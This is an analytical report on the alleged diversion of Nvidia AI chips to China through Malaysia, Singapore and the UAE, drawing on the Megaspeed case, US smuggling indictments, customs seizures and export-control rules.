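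Megaspeed's own records show that it planned to handle more than $4.6 billion in hardware. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which total about $13.3 billion. One was for an $804 million order of Nvidia's GB300 systems, and some orders involved an American supplier with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker blacklisted by the US government.

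The total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it does not measure what Megaspeed bought. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or whether any necessary licences had been obtained, and the records did not show any hardware reaching China. The records are consistent with imports above $4.6 billion, but they do not provide the evidence missing for The Information's claim.

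Other tracing has produced much smaller numbers. The New York Times linked nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to Alice Huang, Stanciuc reports. At eight chips each, that would be about 3,200 chips, just over 1 per cent of 240,000. A link to one of her companies also does not prove that a server went to China. In its wider search of trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. That is very likely, since smugglers have good reason to keep the names of restricted chips off customs forms, but $13.4 million is still far below $7.5 billion.

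On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed said that it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its AI chips and assess its compliance with export controls. It did not disclose how many chips it owned or which models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. It also did not say what American inspectors had examined on their visits or whether they had found any violations.

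A good inventory could test much of The Information's claim, because 240,000 missing chips would be very hard to hide from an auditor who compared serial numbers with purchase records. Only counting machines would be less convincing, because fakes could be included in the count. In a separate case, American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of Super Micro, and allege that they used fake equipment to pass inventory audits. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. Megaspeed is also paying for its own inventory and has not promised to publish it, as far as reports of its announcement show.

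### Renting chips instead of moving them

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China. It can rent the chip in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and programs over the internet and download the results, including any AI model it has trained there.

American export rules in 2024 and 2025 dealt mainly with where a chip went and who received it, so smuggling a chip into China was illegal, but renting out remote access to the same chip could be lawful. Renting also leaves the American government with more control, because inspectors can visit the data centre and the owner can cut the customer off. Neither is possible once a server is in a private building in China. However, counting the machines during a visit would not show who was using them. The American government addressed remote access in its rule of November 2026.

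Megaspeed's best-documented Chinese connection is a rental customer, Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore subsidiary of the technology group Alibaba. Because Alibaba is Chinese, Apex would have needed an American licence to buy restricted chips, even for a data centre outside China. It could rent them from Megaspeed without a licence, as long as Megaspeed was allowed to have them.

Two entries from March 2025 in the records that Reuters reviewed show how large this business was meant to be. Apex was to pay refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, under a supply agreement that ran to March 2028. Another agreement, for $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.)

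Both deposits come to about $3.45 million a unit, far more than a single server costs, so the units were probably whole racks of connected machines. Apex seems to have provided much of the money to buy them. According to CNA, a person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies and took some of their assets as security. The same person said such prepayments are common between data centre firms and their customers.

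That is plausible, since few companies that lease out chips could buy billions of dollars' worth of them without a customer's money. But Apex would then have carried much of the cost and risk of owning the hardware, while Megaspeed remained the owner on paper. That distinction mattered a great deal because American rules depended on who received the chips.

Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Nothing in the Reuters records contradicts this, and renting machines in Southeast Asia would not be diversion if the machines stayed there. The records do not show who ultimately used the computing power. Apex may have wanted it for Alibaba's engineers in China, for its cloud customers in Southeast Asia, or for both.

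### Three governments and one company

American officials started investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). On 24 June officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited Megaspeed to check on hardware it had received.

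Singapore's police had been investigating the same company since February. The home affairs ministry says the police first learned of the American interest on the day of that visit. For about four months, two friendly governments were looking into the same company, and at least one did not know about the other's inquiry.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. By then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay, and Megaspeed had made front-page news over reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the department still had to explain "why this took so long". Democrats in the House of Representatives are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's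 handling of the case.

The listing requires a licence for any item covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse to grant one. It binds every supplier, unlike Nvidia's own no-sell list. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred. The Justice and Commerce departments have promised to pursue any crimes Megaspeed may have committed but have not announced charges.

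Police in Singapore are investigating whether servers declared for Malaysia went somewhere else. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The decision does not clear Megaspeed, which is still under investigation along with six individuals, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began.

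Super Micro says Megaspeed has never been its customer. If that is true, Super Micro's sales files would be more useful against the defendants in the Aperia case than against Megaspeed, unless Megaspeed bought the servers through a reseller.

Finding out where the hardware went now depends largely on Malaysia. Its trade ministry is working with customs to determine whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of the chips it imported, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The ministry says Speedmatrix "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country.

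Malaysia may have had little chance to collect such evidence. Speedmatrix needed no permit to import the chips, and until July 2025 it did not need one of the new AI chip permits to export them. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed a month before that requirement began. For chips exported before July 2025, investigators will have to rely on ordinary customs declarations, which are useful only if the exporter described the goods honestly.

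## AI servers re-exported through Malaysia

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that he had yet to see a document showing that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported AI chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. By then American prosecutors had accused a Californian businessman of sending servers to China through Malaysia, and Malaysian customs had seized about a hundred servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. At the end of the month a Taiwanese manufacturer traced a rack of Nvidia chips that was reportedly in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. These cases don't directly contradict the minister, who was speaking only about data-centre tenants.

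### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people over servers made by Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Each is charged with three counts of conspiracy, to break export-control law, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Chang was a fugitive when the department announced the charges.

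The buyer on paper was a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives what to order, while working with brokers who had customers in China. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its site in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

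Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not claim that all of them went to China, but they allege that at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no reason for the rush, which may have been related to the AI Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline.

Prosecutors have not said which country Company-1 was in. The Justice Department says only that the servers went from Taiwan to "elsewhere in Southeast Asia", so it could have been Malaysia. The case is therefore better evidence of how such a scheme might work than of what happened in Malaysia.

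Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts as Company-1's orders grew. They put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. The leases mattered because a company with nowhere to install its servers is unlikely to be their end user.

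The conspirators also allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Super Micro's auditors saw some of them in August 2025. Before an inspection by the US Commerce Department that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then stuck them on the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men doing this.

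The Justice Department does not say what first drew investigators to the scheme, or whether the December inspectors realised they were looking at replicas. The footage and the defendants' encrypted messages should be strong evidence at trial if they show what prosecutors say. But investigators may have obtained both only after they had suspects.

Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says the accused deceived the company. The charges partly support his claim, since prosecutors describe the compliance team as a target of the deception. But two of the three accused held senior jobs at Super Micro, and the company made the sales. Its independent directors have opened an investigation that also covers its export compliance programme.

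### Earthmade and the 27 servers

In the second American case, a federal grand jury in California indicted Greg Lui, who owns the Los Angeles-area technology supplier Earthmade Computer, on 29 September 2026. Federal authorities arrested him two days later. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others sent more than $300 million worth of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Lui is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The court file listed no lawyer for him when the Los Angeles Times published *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), and the newspaper had been unable to reach him.

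Earthmade allegedly bought the servers from American manufacturers and gave the manufacturers false documents naming end users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where such a sale still needed no American licence. Freight forwarders then allegedly shipped the servers to China, where prosecutors say the customers included the Chinese government.

In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. A packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

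Lui may have been willing to tell a government official this because Malaysia did not yet have its AI chip permit rule, and Lui needed to mislead the manufacturers and the American authorities instead. The email may have answered an official's question. If so, somebody in the Malaysian government was asking about these servers long before the scandals of 2026. The newspaper does not name the official or report what the official did with the information.

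Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). These payments are unusual because exporters normally pay shipping companies to carry their goods. The shipping companies may have been passing on the real buyers' money or buying the servers in their own names.

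The 27 servers cost $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each, which is a believable price for a machine with eight H100s. At that price, the whole $300 million would have bought a little over 1,000 servers. In the Super Micro case, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds" of diverted servers, but the $510 million worth allegedly diverted in the spring of 2025 would come to about 1,800 at the same price. Some of those servers held newer, more expensive chips, which would lower the number, but "hundreds" still sounds like an understatement.

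The evidence against Lui includes bank records, emails and the packing list. As in the New York case, the authorities have not disclosed what prompted the investigation. The FBI, the Commerce Department and a Pentagon investigative service are investigating the case jointly, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

### Servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport

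On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport, worth about $13 million, whose papers described them as computer components. On 15 October, they stopped another 30 in the airport's free zone, worth RM49.5 million (about $12 million), whose papers described them as ordinary electronic goods. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, relaying a Reuters report, says the October shipment was on its way from one Asian country to another.

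The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, suspects the same group was behind both shipments. She linked the group to at least five cases worth more than $25 million in total. Since the two known seizures account for almost all of that, the other cases must have been small or have involved goods that customs did not seize. Officers have summoned a Malaysian company to help with the October investigation, but the reports do not name it or mention any charges.

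Customs has not identified the chips or either country. China is the obvious guess for the destination because buyers there have the strongest reason to pay for smuggled chips. The October servers were worth about $400,000 each, compared with $180,000 in June, so the two shipments probably held different models. It is also unclear whether a tip-off, a routine inspection or something odd in the paperwork led officers to the servers.

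False descriptions like these also limit what trade data can show. The 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia that C4ADS found for 2023 to 2025 averaged about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one H100 server. The servers from the two airport seizures were worth nearly twice as much as all 50 shipments combined.

The group counted only chips named in the records, so it would have missed servers declared as "computer components". The 50 shipments show that some exporters openly declared restricted chips bound for China, perhaps because the country of export had no rule against shipping them there.

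### A rack of 72 chips in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. The Taiwanese company Gigabyte had assembled the rack, and Bloomberg had found its serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte checked the numbers against its records and announced on 30 November that they matched shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

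The serial numbers became available because of a bank loan in China. NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, or about $14 million. A lender needs the serial number to identify exactly which machine it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. Smugglers can mislabel a server to hide it from customs, but its owner cannot easily use it as collateral without describing it correctly.

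The loan seems large for a single rack. Megaspeed's records suggest deposits of about $3.45 million for each comparable system, so the borrower probably pledged other equipment too. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million in AI computing equipment to raise money. Much of that equipment was listed at the same data centre. Some of the $270 million in equipment may not have been restricted.

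Gigabyte said it had obtained the required export permits and that its customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. Gigabyte had supplied the rack as a sample unit. The shipment was probably legal under the American rules of the time unless the customer had a Chinese parent company, but Gigabyte has not named the customer. It says it has asked for an explanation and will stop supplying the customer if the customer broke the agreement.

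The serial numbers connect Gigabyte's factory with Shanghai, but they do not show who moved the rack or when. The Malaysian customer may have sent it to China or sold it to somebody who did. The rack may never have entered Malaysia, if the customer took delivery in another country. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack. Gigabyte reportedly said its customer was not one of the companies the United States had just blacklisted.

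The rack was most likely there, although none of the reports describes anyone inspecting it in person. To list a machine it did not have, the borrower, Shanghai Shuoyao, would have needed the real serial numbers of a rack delivered to somebody else.

Smugglers can send such racks by ordinary freight, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had earlier argued that they were too big and heavy to smuggle easily. Freight companies move heavier machines every day, and a false description on the shipping papers works as well for a large crate as for a small one.

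### What Malaysia's permit rule covers

On 14 July 2025, before Gigabyte shipped the rack, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) introduced a rule on AI chips leaving the country. The week before, Bloomberg had reported that Washington planned to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025).

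The Rakyat Post's article on the Gigabyte case nevertheless said that the government "admits it lacks specific laws to stop physical chip re-exports", but it quoted no official saying this. Three MITI documents show that Malaysian law does cover physical re-export, though they differ on which shipments need permission. They are the press statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the legal order *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), and the instructions for companies in *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*.

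| Document | Chips covered | What the exporter must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press statement | High-performance AI chips of US origin | Get a permit for every export, transshipment or transit |
| Directive | Chips above set performance levels, from any country | Give 30 days' notice if it knows or has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction; then get a permit if officials allow the shipment |
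| Industry guideline | Same as the directive | Send in an assessment form 30 days ahead for any such chip; officials then decide whether it needs a permit |

The directive's list includes computers that contain the chips, so it covers AI servers. Its performance levels largely follow the American ones. The guideline adds that the rule applies in free zones, which matters for a shipment like the one in October.

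The differences arise because the directive relies on the catch-all control in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010. That control depends on there being a "restricted activity", meaning work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with somebody who does such work. A Chinese internet company buying servers to train a chatbot would not obviously be engaged in one. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to restricted activity does not have to notify anyone. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips* leaves open how far the ministry will pursue sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

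The narrow reading still covers some sales that look commercial. If a Chinese institute works on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, selling it a server could be a transaction with a person engaged in a restricted activity, even if the institute wants the server for something else. However, the exporter would have to know or suspect that the institute does missile work, which a buyer has little reason to disclose.

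In practice the authorities seem to read the rule more broadly. Under the guideline, companies are supposed to submit the form whenever a chip meets the specifications, whether or not anyone suspects a link to weapons. Customs also treated the servers it seized in June as goods that needed a permit. A defendant could argue that a guideline cannot create a duty that is missing from the act, and no court appears to have ruled on this. Customs may not need to win that argument in airport cases, because it can also rely on false declarations.

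An exporter who applies for a permit must attach a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin. For a restricted Nvidia chip going from Malaysia to China, that means an American licence, which the US government refuses by default. When the Malaysian rule applies, it therefore comes close to banning such shipments. An individual who knowingly breaks it faces up to ten years in prison, and a company can be fined up to RM20 million. Penalties are lower for people who break it unknowingly.

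The newspaper's claim may come from a remark Johari made to reporters on 12 November. He said he could not see what law he would use to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, if it had bought chips for its own data-centre use, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). But he was talking about chips that stayed in Malaysia. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the same month that the 2010 act and the ministry's chip rule already provided controls.

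The ministry said the directive was meant to close a gap while it considered adding AI chips to Malaysia's main list of strategic goods. Listing them would remove most of the doubt, because listed goods need a permit however the buyer plans to use them. The directive came too late to affect Earthmade's alleged shipments, which ended in 2024. It could apply to the Shanghai rack if the rack passed through Malaysia.

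### Malaysia's position and its data centres

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, and its officials say they therefore have little idea where the chips are. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of the importers, and had earlier urged Nvidia to share its records on Malaysian customers.

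This complaint is partly fair, since American manufacturers and their dealers know more about their customers than Malaysian customs does. But Malaysia must have import declarations that name the companies bringing in servers. Officials probably cannot pick out the relevant shipments without some idea of which companies to check, because importers declare AI servers as computers, along with many other machines.

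Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them without using them, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*. This is hard to reconcile with his statement the same month that he had seen no documents showing tenants doing this. He may have been repeating what officials or the industry had told him while he waited for shipping manifests that could support an accusation.

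The government also plans a law that would make data centres disclose who runs them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many chips they import. The electricity figure could help distinguish thousands of working AI servers, which use a lot of power, from replicas in a warehouse, which use none. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, operators would have to declare only the chips that American export controls cover.

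Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. It approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all investment it approved in that period. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that new American restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027 in the worst case, with six months of disruption and a quarter of ongoing construction postponed. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia and three of its neighbours, so some disruption has already begun.

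Stopping re-exports should suit Malaysia's interests. Servers that only pass through the airport earn no rent for data centres and put everyone else's supply of chips at risk. Limits on Chinese customers are much more awkward for the government. Industry insiders estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, and China is Malaysia's largest trading partner.

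Malaysia has told data centres to follow the new American rules and to stop doing business with the blacklisted Megaspeed companies. It has also signed a trade agreement with Washington that includes an article on aligning export controls, which an opposition member of parliament feared would draw the country into Washington's rivalry with China, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing and making chips there, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*.

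## AI chips in the United Arab Emirates

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with diverting AI chips to China through the United Arab Emirates. American officials worried about that route for years, and since late 2023 exporters have needed an American licence to send restricted chips to the UAE. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department dropped the requirement for a short list of recipients, including G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose Chinese connections had worried officials. Exporters still need a licence to send restricted chips to any other company in the country.

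### Reports of smuggling, but no charges

The public claim that smugglers used the UAE to send AI chips to China rests largely on one unnamed source. In January 2025, Reuters' *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips, source says* (2025) reported the source's claim that organised smuggling to China had been tracked out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The reported statement does not identify any company, shipment or quantity. Prosecutors have since brought cases involving Singapore and Malaysia, which makes the source more believable, but nothing similar has followed for the UAE.

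David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, said in May 2026 that exporters typically send controlled technology to a third country such as Turkey, the UAE or the Maldives, and that it then goes on to Russia or China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes him and also covers the cheap, ordinary chips found in Russian missiles. His remark is weaker evidence because he was describing a general pattern and did not mention a case of AI chips passing through the Emirates.

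EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted five American prosecutions at the start of December, with transit points in Southeast Asia. In a Florida case that Gerut describes, prosecutors said a scheme used a fake property company in Tampa to send 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In another case, three people allegedly invented Thai buyers to order 750 servers for $170 million. A company's compliance controls stopped the purchase.

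The licence requirement may explain this pattern. Before November 2026, exporters had to apply for a licence to ship to Dubai, but usually not to Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore, so anyone using a false end user had good reason to avoid the Emirates. But as Rybicki noted, such investigations often take years, so the lack of a case so far does not show that no chips got through.

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The UAE already had a licence requirement, so its absence from this list doesn't settle whether it poses a similar risk.

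### G42's Chinese connections

The 2023 requirement applied to the UAE because American export rules placed it in a group of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Exporters needed a licence to send restricted chips to any country in that group, so the requirement did not depend on evidence that anyone in the UAE had smuggled chips.

Earlier US administrations feared that the technology behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips could leak to China if the UAE had access to it, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. G42 was the company most likely to buy such chips in large numbers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it.

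In 2024, G42 gave up its equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Microsoft holds a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and a seat on its board. These changes removed two obvious Chinese ties and gave an American company some insight into G42's business, but they did not determine who could rent G42's computers.

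### The 2025 agreement and the first large licences

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. The main project is a data-centre campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. Its planned capacity is five gigawatts, more than three times that of all the data centres in Malaysia. The preliminary terms reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

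The licences that followed were much smaller. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, and that licences granted that September allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Later in November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, a far more powerful chip, if it met security and reporting requirements, which the department described only in general terms.

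Individual licences gave officials a file on each buyer and limited what it could receive. But Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* describes a laborious licensing process that could take months and often ran late, even for American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Who needs a licence since July 2026

On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the group that includes the United States' closest export-control partners. It kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted particular recipients. The table follows the text of the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The November 2026 rule kept an exception for approved recipients, according to Holland & Knight.

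| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for AI chips? | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies | No | State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify |
| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes | The bureau intends to review applications favourably |
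| Any other company | Yes | May apply to join the approved list |

The July rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved recipient can buy, so the 35,000 that G42 could buy under its earlier licence is no longer a maximum.

G42 and Core42 had 270 days to become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval. The rule does not define the term. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

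A majority American owner could appoint the managers and decide which customers to accept, but if G42 merely registered a holding company in the United States, Sheikh Tahnoon could keep the same control. The condition appears only in the rule's explanatory text. The binding part gives an expiry date, which the bureau can change by notice, and does not mention American ownership.

### Checks on access, reporting and inspection

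Approval covers a company's own use of chips, and the bureau's other restrictions still apply. The final consignee and every end user must be on the approved list. Without a licence, G42 could not lawfully sell a server to an unapproved company in Dubai or to a buyer in China.

Remote access was a larger gap. The July rule does not mention it, so the main safeguard dates from 19 November 2026. Exporters anywhere now need a licence if they know that restricted chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With eight chips in each server, that is fewer than 100 servers, a tiny part of the planned campus. An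 operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. A data centre that later starts providing more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers needs authorisation, according to The National Law Review. Operators that were already above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems" is exempt if the parties submit a report online. Such systems choose which products or posts to show a user. A Chinese social-media company could therefore still rent many chips in Abu Dhabi to rank videos. An outsider could not easily tell from the building's electricity use whether the company was also training a model on them.

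Exporters do much of the checking. They must obtain information about how a data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. This gives Nvidia's distributors a strong reason to ask questions. But they have to rely on records kept by the data centre, which earns money from the customers it is supposed to screen.

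Under the published rules, an exporter that uses the exemption for American companies in Malaysia or Singapore must report the shipment to the bureau. The July rule imposes no comparable duty on chip shipments to approved recipients in the UAE, although exporters must still keep ordinary export records. G42's 2025 authorisation came with reporting requirements, but it is unclear whether any of them still apply to chips it buys without a licence.

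The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities on inspections. The July rule does not specify how often the officer should visit approved data centres, or whether visits can be unannounced. To identify remote users, the officer would also need access to customer accounts and activity logs.

### The dispute over the exemption

Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the July change will strengthen AI security and has called some of the commentary on it inaccurate. Supporters of this approach can point to the small number of recipients. American officials know who they are and where their largest sites will be. Several are American companies that would risk prosecution at home, and a company such as Microsoft would probably notice from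 its own accounts if a rack disappeared from one of its sites.

This argument is good for stolen or resold hardware but less convincing for remote use, which was the critics' main complaint. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports their warning that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. The November rule answers much of that objection on paper. Its success depends on identifying each customer's real owner, and the Megaspeed case shows how long ownership can stay unresolved.

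The bureau maintains that its older rules already required a licence when a Chinese-owned company was the main remote user of a data centre's computing capacity, even if another company owned the chips. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims about past data-centre projects open to challenge. Companies in the UAE and elsewhere that believed remote rental was lawful before November may now face questions about old contracts.

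Critics also object to the reasons for the exemption. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's trade controls, but it emphasized the country's investment in the United States and its help in the war against Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the department credited the UAE with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes that began in February. An American official told the Hindustan Times that the UAE's decision to fight showed it was a reliable ally. The UAE may be a reliable ally against Iran, but that is poor evidence of how an Emirati company would treat a paying Chinese customer.

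Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, and the White House denies any conflict. The timing does not prove that the investment bought the exemption, because the UAE had begun lobbying for chips under President Biden and the war gave Washington a separate reason to reward it.

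Political favour could still weaken the conditions on G42's approval when it comes up for renewal. The commerce secretary decides such requests after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The bureau has said it considers an applicant's compliance record, but it has not published a minimum standard. An administration that wanted to keep the UAE's support could renew the approval without requiring a change of ownership.

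### Dubai's traders and Emirati law

The approved recipients have little in common with the small Dubai trading firms that handled Khan's centrifuge parts. Aryash Trading Company was a name and an address on SCOPE's papers, and a trafficker could have replaced it in weeks. G42 cannot easily move a campus or continue under another name. It also wants to keep its chips, while Aryash's only role in this trade was apparently to pass goods on. Small traders can still take part legally, however. The final consignee and end users must have approval, but the purchaser and any intermediate consignee need not, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). A Dubai trader could therefore buy servers for Core42 without a licence, and a dishonest trader could falsely claim to be buying for Core42.

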